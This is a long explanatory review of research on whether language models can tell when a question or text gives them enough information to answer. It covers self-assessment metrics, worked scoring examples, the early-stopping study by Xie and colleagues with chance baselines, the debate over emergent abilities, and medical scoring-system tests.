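# Can language models tell when they have enough information to answer, and does the ability grow with model size?

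## What does it mean for a model to report that it has enough information?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. People often ask these models questions without supplying all the facts needed to answer them. *Self-assessment* is a model's statement, when asked, about whether it can answer a question or how likely its answer is to be right. Developers would like to rely on these statements because a system that flags questions it can't answer can then ask for the missing fact, search for it, or pass the question to a person.

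Studies disagree on whether larger models make better self-assessments. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found the ability weak in a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of size) and much stronger in one with 70 billion. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on how often they decline questions that have no definite answer. The two teams measured different things. Xie and colleagues asked each model whether the text it was given was enough, while Kirichenko and colleagues put the questions to the models and checked whether they declined to answer.

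### A missing fact and an unlearned fact

In one question used by Kirichenko and colleagues, a pet owner says a vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms, but the owner has not given the weight, and a model cannot learn it from training. A good reply asks for the weight, or states the rule without giving a dose.

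Now suppose the owner gives the weight but asks for the usual dose in some rare canine disease. The question is complete and veterinary references contain the answer, but the model may never have learned it. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "data uncertainty" for cases like the missing weight and "model uncertainty" for cases like the unlearned dose. The distinction matters in practice because the model should ask the user for missing details, but use search or another tool to find what it hasn't learned.

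The distinction also affects comparisons between small and large models. The dog's weight is missing for every model, so every model can take the same test. But models differ in which facts they haven't learned, so Ren and colleagues count a question as beyond a model only after that model has failed it. A larger model fails fewer questions, and the ones it still fails are probably harder, so small and large models are tested on different sets of questions.

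A model that can tell when a problem lacks information may be much worse at telling when a problem is too hard for it. On F1, a scale where 100 is perfect, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B scored 73 at recognising maths problems with a premise removed and 25 at recognising problems that were complete but too hard for it.

Many benchmarks also contain other sorts of unanswerable question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: questions that leave out a necessary fact, questions whose accompanying passage leaves one out, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. All three call for *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer, but a user could supply what is missing only in the first two.

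### When the given facts settle the answer

A model can have enough information to answer a question even when some details are missing. Suppose the owner asks only whether the dose exceeds 10 mg, and mentions that the dog weighs more than 3 kg. The answer is yes for every weight in that range, so the model doesn't need the exact weight.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. Let Ω be the set of all complete descriptions of the situation that fit both the stated facts and the rules of the problem, and let Y(ω) be the answer under a description ω. The information is sufficient if Y(ω) is the same for every ω in Ω, meaning that every way of filling in the missing facts gives the same answer. In the original dog question, a weight of 4 kg gives 20 mg and a weight of 40 kg gives 200 mg, so the information is insufficient.

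*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses medical scoring systems, for which anyone can check by hand whether the information is sufficient. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The known items are enough to classify a patient if the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow are on the same side of that threshold.

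A patient aged 80 with heart failure already has two points, so the missing items cannot change the verdict. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anywhere from 1 to 4. The second record leaves the question open even though it contains three facts, one more than the first. Counting the known facts is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the missing ones could change the verdict.

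Huang and colleagues also measure how much information is missing, as the smallest number of further facts that would settle the answer in every case. In their example, a hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If it has gills, that fact alone identifies it as the shark, but one fact is not guaranteed to be enough.

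A question can also be unclear without lacking any fact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes this problem, ambiguity, from underspecification. "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" is underspecified because it has only one reading but doesn't say how many eggs Janet had at the start. An ambiguous question has several readings, and each may have an answer.

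The strict definition works best where someone has listed the facts that can vary. Ordinary prose has no such list, and Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, use a looser test, under which a text is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, they count it as sufficient, because the country is then almost certainly France. A text can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test covers only whether the text supports an answer.

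Whether a text is sufficient is also a separate question from whether a model can answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient, in part because they had learned the missing information in training. The models also gave some wrong answers when the text was sufficient. A model may therefore be correct to give different replies to "Can you answer this?" and "Does this passage contain the answer?"

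### Size and training

A model with 1 billion parameters fits on a phone, while one with 70 billion needs a server or a powerful workstation. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, because models of equal size differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and some use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion at a time. Companies selling the strongest models mostly keep the sizes secret, so the cleanest comparisons come from open-weight families, whose developers let anyone download several sizes of broadly similar models.

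In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of the facts it can later recall. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to pick one of five confidence labels, and it almost always chose "certain" or "no idea".

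*Instruction tuning* teaches a model to follow requests and output formats, usually from examples of good responses. Developers often add training on human preferences between responses. These stages make it easier to get a model to assess itself, but they may also distort its assessments. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the confidence of base models matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, and that later training tends to weaken the match even when accuracy rises. They point to benchmark scoring as a likely incentive. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

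*Reasoning training* teaches a model to work through a problem at length before giving its final answer, often by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding. Ren and colleagues suspect that this training builds in an assumption that every problem has a solution.

### Scoring a self-assessment

Papers on this subject report half a dozen scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose Model A answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and states its confidence in each answer. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 50% in the other five, two of which are right.

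**Precision, recall and F1** apply to yes/no judgements, so here any confidence above 50% counts as a "yes, I can answer this". Five of Model A's answers get a yes, and four of those are right. Precision, the share of yeses that are correct, is 4/5, or 0.80. Recall, the share of right answers that received a yes, is 4/6, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or 0.73. When the judgement is "this text is sufficient", low precision means that many of the texts the model labels sufficient lack the answer, and low recall means that it labels many texts insufficient when they contain the answer.

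**Calibration** is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. An ECE of zero is perfect. Model A is right on 80% of the answers it gave 90% confidence and on 40% of those it gave 50%, so both gaps are 0.10 and its ECE is 0.10.

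**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The sum is 2.10, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.21.

**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in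 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24, or 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1.

Two other hypothetical models have the same ten answers. Model B writes 60% beside every answer. Model C writes 90% beside every right answer and 80% beside every wrong one.

| | Model A (90% or 50%, with some errors) | Model B (always 60%) | Model C (90% if right, 80% if wrong) |
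|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help in deciding which answers to trust. Model C is badly overconfident, yet it gives every right answer a higher score than every wrong one, so anyone who knew to set the cut-off at 85% rather than 50% could raise its F1 to 1.00.

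F1 can be misleading here. Models B and C score higher than Model A only by answering yes every time. On a test where yes is correct for half the cases, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 and flipping a coin gives 0.50, so a score in that range is not evidence of any ability.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it splits into parts that measure them separately. It equals the calibration error in squared form, minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy), plus a constant set by the overall accuracy. For Model A that is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24. For Model B it is 0 − 0 + 0.24, because Model B has no calibration error and no discrimination.

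Real models come close to both extremes. Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Over 842 questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE, about 0.03 against 0.07, but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score. It stayed near the models' overall accuracy, much as Model B's does. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model closer to Model C. When judging whether conclusions followed logically, it said yes every time, although the gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions well above invalid ones. Applying a single adjusted cut-off to that gap brought the accuracy of its verdicts to 81%.

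Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. With some labelled answers, a developer can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, did this with 200 questions per task. Google's Gemma3-1B answered only about a quarter of a set of school science questions correctly while stating near-maximum confidence, and the correction cut its ECE from 0.69 to 0.03. Its AUROC stayed at 0.52 because the rescaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence. Discrimination is therefore a better measure of whether larger models judge their own limits better.

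### What a model writes, does and encodes

All these scores need a signal to work on, and researchers take it from three places.

The most direct evidence is the model's *report*, which is its reply when asked whether it can answer or how sure it is. The reply depends heavily on how the question is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, to rate how sure they were from 0 to 100. Separately, they offered the same models a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. The ratings and the choices were essentially unrelated. Nearly nine in ten ratings were 90 or higher, yet the models still passed on 27% of those questions. Stronger models may be more consistent than these small, older ones, but the reply to a single phrasing is weak evidence about any model.

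*Behaviour* is what the model does when nobody asks it to assess itself. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it doesn't directly answer the question, which includes expressing uncertainty and pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. They used another language model to classify the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models on such tests mean little.

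The *internal signal* lies in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. Kamiński and colleagues run a model on hundreds of answerable and unanswerable prompts without letting it reply, record the activations at the end of each prompt, and train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. On held-out prompts, their probes reached average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 across six models.

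Such figures can overstate the model's ability. If the unanswerable questions come from a different source than the answerable ones, a probe can succeed by detecting differences in vocabulary. On a set that mixes philosophical puzzles with trivia, Kamiński and colleagues got 0.94 from word counts alone. A better test uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether a needed fact is missing. The probes succeeded on those pairs and word counts failed, which is good evidence that activations carry information about what is missing.

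A successful probe shows that an outside observer can extract information from a model's activations, but not whether the model's replies depend on that information. Du and Hu (2026) used activations to distinguish impossible maths and programming questions from possible ones in models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters (*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*). The same models could still reply that the cotangent of −540° is 0, when it is undefined.

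*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared several signals on the same questions in five models of 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. The probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.64 to 0.84) but barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). A system that relies only on low confidence therefore cannot distinguish a wrong answer from an unanswerable question. Probes scored 0.97 or more at detecting unanswerable questions, though word counts also scored 0.87. On real users' questions, some of which rested on false assumptions, word counts fell to 0.59 and probes to roughly 0.7, while asking the models directly scored at most 0.67.

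## Where does the claim that larger models can judge sufficiency come from?

Xie and colleagues wanted to save computing time by making a language model stop reading a long document once it had read enough to answer a question. Models normally process the whole document, even when the first page contains the answer. The simplest method the team tried was to ask the model whether it had read enough. Larger models were better at judging this, and the team called the ability "emergent". The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and also circulates under the title *Language Models (Mostly) Know When to Stop Reading*.

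### How the test worked

The team used six sets of 600 questions with known answers. In three sets, the answer to each question is in a single passage. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, Natural Questions has real search queries, and a code set has questions about one function hidden among others. The other three sets require several facts. HotpotQA and MuSiQue combine statements from different passages, and in an artificial set, the model must look up one entry to learn which entry to look up next. The short texts average roughly 1,700 to 3,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and the long ones about 23,000.

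A model received the first 10% of a text, then the first 20%, and so on. After each step, it was prompted to judge whether the text so far contained enough information to answer the question, and to reply only with yes or no in double square brackets. After the first yes, it received no more text and answered the question. If it never replied yes, it received the whole text.

Xie and colleagues scored the replies using the position of the last fact needed for the answer. If that fact lies 43% of the way through a text, the first four steps count as insufficient and the remaining six as sufficient. A yes at the third step is a false alarm, and a no at the eighth is a miss.

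The table gives the F1 score (0 to 100) of each model's yes/no replies, then the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with and without early stopping. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers.

| Model | F1 of yes/no replies | Short texts, stopping at its own yes | Short texts, reading everything | Long texts, stopping at its own yes | Long texts, reading everything |
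|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 69.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 59.1 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 50.0 |

F1 rises with each increase in model size. Xie and colleagues attribute this to instruction following, because the method works only if the model follows the prompt, and larger models do that better. They did not test this explanation separately, though probes on the same four models scored between 87 and 91, with little difference between the smallest and the largest.

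### What a rule that ignores the text would score

An F1 of 52.6 means little unless we know what a model could score without understanding the text. Xie and colleagues compare their F1 scores with those of trained classifiers but don't give this baseline. The baselines below are not in their paper, but readers can calculate them from its design.

Suppose again that yes is correct in half of all cases. A smarter rule than flipping a coin or always saying yes goes by position alone, and says yes once the model has read some fixed fraction *c* of the text. F1 equals twice the number of correct yeses, divided by the number of yeses plus the number of sufficient cases. If the last needed fact is equally likely to lie anywhere in the text, correct yeses make up (1 − *c*²)/2 of all cases, yeses make up 1 − *c*, and sufficient cases make up 1/2. That gives

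F1 = (1 − *c*²) / (1.5 − *c*)

which is highest when *c* is about 0.38. The rule then scores 0.76 without looking at a single word.

In the real experiment, the step that contained the needed fact already counted as sufficient, so about 55% of cases were sufficient rather than half. This slightly favored a model that answered yes and raised all three baselines.

| Rule | Half of cases sufficient | Ten steps, as in the experiment |
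|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Always say yes | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Say yes from about 40% of the text onwards | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Llama 1B's F1 score of 52.6 matches a coin flip. Ministral 8B's 69.7 is just short of the score for always answering yes, and Qwen 14B's 78.3 equals that of the position rule. Only Llama 70B clearly beats all three baselines, scoring about five points above the position rule, the best of them. It is therefore the only one of the four models whose F1 score is evidence that it judged the content of the text.

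The position rule is a demanding comparison because a model that has seen only part of a text doesn't know how much is left. The model could only approximate the rule by saying yes when the text so far seemed long. The assumption about where the facts lie is reasonable, since Xie and colleagues report that they spread the facts evenly, and the average position is close to the middle in every group of datasets.

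The comparison also depends on how the team averaged F1. Their appendix describes false positives as stopping too early and false negatives as reading more than necessary, which fits the ordinary F1 for the verdict "sufficient". The appendix doesn't confirm this, though, and some researchers instead average the F1 for yes and the F1 for no. With that average, a coin flip still scores 0.50, but always answering yes drops to 0.35 because the F1 for no is zero. The best position rule, which answers yes from 60% of the text onwards, scores 0.75. Ministral 8B would then be far above a model that always answers yes, and Qwen 14B would be three points above the position rule instead of level with it. Llama 1B would score about the same as a coin flip with either method.

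Averaging across question types matters less. In the appendix, the probes' overall F1 is the plain mean of their scores on single-passage and multi-passage questions. For Llama 1B, those scores are 85.7 and 90.9, and their mean is 88.3. The prompted scores are probably calculated the same way. This averaging barely changes the baselines because the needed facts are near the middle in both groups.

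### What stopping early cost

Accuracy helps to distinguish models from simple rules with the same F1. A rule that always stopped at 40% of the text would miss the needed fact in 60% of cases and lose most of those answers. Qwen 14B has the same F1 as that rule, but on short texts with single-passage questions its accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 52.0%, a loss of about a tenth of its right answers. To miss the needed fact only a tenth of the time, a fixed rule would have to read 90% of every text, and its F1 would be 0.51. Qwen 14B must therefore have been responding to what the texts contained.

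This comparison is rough because a model that stops too early can sometimes answer from memory, and one that stops at the right point may do better because it skips the distracting text that follows. Still, the share of right answers lost on these questions falls as models get larger, from 36% for Llama 1B to 19% for Ministral 8B, 10% for Qwen 14B and 7% for Llama 70B.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it penalises stopping too early but not reading too much. A model that said no at every step would read the whole text and lose no accuracy. Prompting cut the amount of text read by a factor of 1.42 on average for the short texts, so the models as a group did not do this, but a model could still reduce its losses simply by becoming more cautious. F1 does penalise excessive caution, so the two figures together are better evidence than either alone.

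On short texts, the 14B and 70B models did better overall when they stopped early than when they read everything. The gain came entirely from questions that need facts from several passages, where Llama 70B rose from 37.1% to 48.3% and Qwen 14B from 30.4% to 38.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that stopping early leaves the key information near the end of the text, where models pay more attention to it. Both models did worse on single-passage questions. The multi-passage gain nearly disappeared on long texts, where Llama 70B lost 2.8 points overall. These results support the claim that larger models stop at better places, but not that they generally gain from stopping early.

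### Four models, one prompt and one label

Of the four models, Meta made the two Llamas, Mistral made the 8B model and Alibaba made the 14B. The models therefore differ in training text and instruction tuning as well as size, and even the two Llamas belong to different releases. If Mistral trains its models less carefully than Alibaba does to answer yes/no prompts, the difference in results would look like an effect of size.

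Xie and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, a fixed random seed removed variation between runs. But a fixed seed doesn't remove the chance variation that comes from which questions were chosen. The team set aside 60 questions per dataset for testing, or 360 in all. If the accuracy figures come from those questions, Llama 70B's three-point gain on short texts amounts to 11 questions and Qwen 14B's gain to four. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, but it could not plausibly produce the 30-point gap in F1 between the smallest and largest models.

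All the prompted scores also come from a single prompt wording. The small models might have done better with a different prompt, such as one that allowed a free-form reply or asked for the missing fact instead of only a verdict.

The labels give each text a single point at which it becomes sufficient, and that point is the same for every model. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. In their example, models had to learn from a series of sample questions how to sort new questions into six types. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model needed nearly all the samples to reach its highest confidence, while Qwen 14B needed only some of them.

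The question in the prompt is whether the text contains enough information, so one label for all models is defensible. But a small model might reply as if the question were whether *it* could answer. Llama 1B got only 14% of the short-text questions right after reading the full text, so its no would often be accurate in that sense but scored as a mistake. The label can also penalise a large model. If an earlier mention or a safe inference settles the answer before the marked passage, a correct yes at that point is scored as a false alarm.

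### A later test of the same idea

Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows When to Stop*, asked newer models whether they had read enough. The models read a long document in pieces of 24,000 characters and kept running notes. In one version of the test, the model rated its confidence that its notes were sufficient from 0 to 100 after each piece, and reading stopped at 99.5 or above. In another, the model simply chose whether to stop or continue after each piece. The main test hid one needed fact in a long text and used 250 questions per model.

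The confidence ratings showed no steady trend with size. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the 14B version stopped too early on 8.4% of questions and the 32B version on 40.8%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models the order was reversed, with 45.6% for the 12B version and 12.0% for the 27B. The cut-off of 99.5 probably explains much of this. A model that writes whole numbers can pass it only by writing 100, so the result depends heavily on how readily the model gives that rating. A model that writes 95 when it has everything it needs never stops, so this test never counts it as stopping too early.

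The plain choice gave results closer to the pattern Xie and colleagues found. Qwen3-14B stopped too early on 5.2% of questions, while two much larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, never did. On a harder test that required several facts, the 14B model stopped before the answer had appeared 17.5% of the time, compared with 4.4% for each of the larger models. The larger models are also newer, so again the differences may not be due to size alone.

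Greater caution explains part of the difference in the one-fact test. When the 14B model reached the needed fact, it always stopped immediately. Qwen3.5-397B read an average of two-thirds of a piece past it, so it stopped too early less often but too late more often. Kimi K2.5 read only a tenth of a piece past it and almost never stopped too early or too late, which caution alone cannot explain.

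### Whether the ability appears suddenly

In research on language models, "emergent" usually means more than "better in larger models". A 2022 position paper by Jason Wei and others defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small ones. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

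The F1 scores from Xie and colleagues show no jump of this kind. They rise by 17 points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, 9 points from 8 to 14 billion, and 5 points from 14 to 70 billion. At 14 billion, the effect of stopping early on short texts changes from a 7-point loss in accuracy to a 1-point gain. Sorting models by whether they gain or lose from stopping therefore makes an ability seem to appear at 14 billion parameters, although F1 rises only modestly there.

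*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form of this effect. Suppose a model's underlying score on a task is *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its size, and a benchmark records only whether *z* exceeds a threshold. As size increases, the underlying score rises steadily with log *s*, but the benchmark result jumps from complete failure to complete success when *z* crosses the threshold.

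Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported cases of emergence come from the choice of metric. Their central example is arithmetic. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵, which goes from 8% to 17%, 33% and 59% as *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, but a test that gives credit only for perfect answers makes the improvement look abrupt. Small test sets exaggerate this, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will probably score zero on 50 questions.

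Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family. When they scored the models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols instead of by perfect answers, the sudden rise became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. The team also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models by introducing a pass mark. They add that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

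Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict metric is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. A smooth metric would be useful if it let researchers predict when the strict one will rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it does. Some tasks also still show a jump under smooth metrics. For example, when models convert words into phonetic symbols, the probability they give to the correct output also changes direction sharply at a certain size.

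Later work found more such cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at different points in their training, measuring the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score as well as accuracy. All three measures started to improve only after the models' error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer's team used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the overall rise in score by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step is a jump from 20% to 90%.

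Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly agrees with both sides. They trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random starting point, and found that on some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The two groups still appeared when performance was measured on a continuous scale. The share of copies that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one copy at each size could see a sudden jump, or none, depending on chance.

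In an experiment closely relevant to yes/no questions about sufficiency, they partly reset Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they had not learned to reply in the required format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. The scores on a knowledge test therefore also depended on whether a model had learned how to reply. The sufficiency prompt also requires a fixed format, and Xie and colleagues tested one trained copy at each size.

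Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked when such skills appeared in ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed near zero and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing of this rise varied from run to run, but it came earlier on average in larger models, and in some runs of the smaller models it never happened. Because probability is continuous, the metric cannot have created these jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

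This debate leaves open whether the ability to judge sufficiency appears suddenly. A model could learn to check a text against a question that way, but results from four models, each trained once and scored by F1 on all-or-nothing replies, can't show whether that happened.

### How a readier yes can look like a new ability

F1 also depends on a model's threshold for answering yes, as with Model C earlier, and training can move that threshold without improving the model's judgement.

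Imagine two models that each judge 100 sufficient and 100 insufficient texts. Internally, both assign every text one of four scores, with identical results.

| Internal score | Sufficient texts | Insufficient texts |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 37 | 2 |
| High | 45 | 14 |
| Low | 13 | 34 |
| Very low | 5 | 50 |

The smaller model outputs yes only when the score is very high, which gives 37 correct yeses and 2 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.53. The larger model outputs yes when the score is high or very high, which gives 82 correct yeses and 16 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.83. These F1 scores almost exactly match those of Llama 1B and Llama 70B. Yet the two imaginary models separate the texts equally well, with an AUROC of 0.88, and lowering the smaller one's cut-off to include high scores would raise its F1 to 0.83.

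Hesitancy can't fully explain the actual gap between the two Llamas. The hesitant model in the example answers yes to only 2% of insufficient texts, so over ten steps it would stop too early on fewer than one text in ten. But Llama 1B lost 37% of its right answers on short texts by stopping when it answered yes, so it often answered yes too soon. Answering yes too readily can't explain its score either, since a model that always answers yes gets 0.71 on the ordinary F1.

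Llama 1B was probably not answering at random, however. In about 80% of texts, a coin tossed at each step would come up yes before the needed fact appeared, far more often than Llama 1B's losses suggest. The model may have had a weak ability to judge sufficiency and a badly placed cut-off, or it may have answered yes at every step for some questions and no at every step for others, regardless of the text. Separate figures for precision and recall would help narrow this down. The probability that each model gave to "yes" at every step would be more useful still, because it would allow a comparison by AUROC.

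## How well do current models judge whether a prompt contains what is needed?

In the test by Xie and colleagues, a model could do fairly well while ignoring the content, because the more of a text it had read, the more likely that portion was to be sufficient. Other tests show a model the whole prompt at once and ask whether information is missing, how much is missing, or what is missing. Recent models do almost perfectly on some of these tests and badly on others. Reasoning before replying helps more consistently than larger size does. None of the tests shows whether a model would hold back an answer if it weren't asked about missing information.

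### Rating a passage

Joren and colleagues studied systems that search for documents and then answer questions from them. To find out whether mistakes came from the search or from the reading, they had to know which retrieved texts contained an answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in 2024, judge this using a prompt based on their definition of sufficient context.

To check this rater, they labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. They made the set difficult by including texts that discuss the subject of the question without answering it. Gemini agreed with 87% of the labels when given only instructions, and with 93% when also given one worked example.

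The precision and recall figures imply that 62 of the 115 texts were sufficient, so a rater that always said "sufficient" would have been right 54% of the time. The worked example cut Gemini's errors from 15 to 8. In four of those 8, Gemini rated a sufficient text insufficient, and in the other four it did the reverse, so the errors didn't come from favouring one answer. A change of seven cases is too small to tell how much examples help in general.

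FLAMe, a smaller Google model with 24 billion parameters, was specially trained to grade text. It agreed with 88% of the labels, about the same as Gemini without the example. A program that only checked whether the text contained the known correct answer scored 81%. That program can't be used in practice because it needs the answer in advance, but its score suggests that many of these judgements didn't require much reasoning.

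### Two patients, one of them decidable

Watanabe and colleagues built a test in October 2026 that is much harder to pass with such shortcuts. Each item describes two patients, and the model has to pick the one whose record has enough information to settle a medical verdict. Both records are missing the same number of facts and are about the same length.

One pair consists of the two CHADS₂ patients described earlier. Each record covers three of the five items on the score, but only Patient A's is enough to determine whether the patient is at high risk of stroke. Patient A is 80 and has heart failure but not diabetes, which means high risk whatever the missing facts are. Patient B, who has high blood pressure, could still fall on either side of the threshold.

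The team made 120 such pairs from 15 scoring systems, for conditions that include appendicitis, pneumonia and internal bleeding. The model replies with only A or B. This format removes the cut-off problem that affected the earlier F1 scores, because a model can't raise its score by saying "sufficient" more readily. The share of correct choices is close in meaning to AUROC, and guessing scores 50%.

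The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got wrong. The last two columns come from versions of the test in which the team added one more fact to one of the records.

| Model | No reasoning | Most reasoning | Most reasoning, fact added to decidable record | Most reasoning, fact added to undecidable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
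| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 |

Without reasoning, all five models did poorly, and Opus 4.5, which got 51 of 120 pairs wrong, was not clearly better than guessing. The task is hard for a model that can write only one letter, because it has to recall the scoring rules, work out the lowest and highest possible totals for two patients, and compare them with the threshold. Reasoning lets it work through these steps in writing. GPT-5.5's error rate fell to 6.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and to 1.7%, or two pairs, at its highest.

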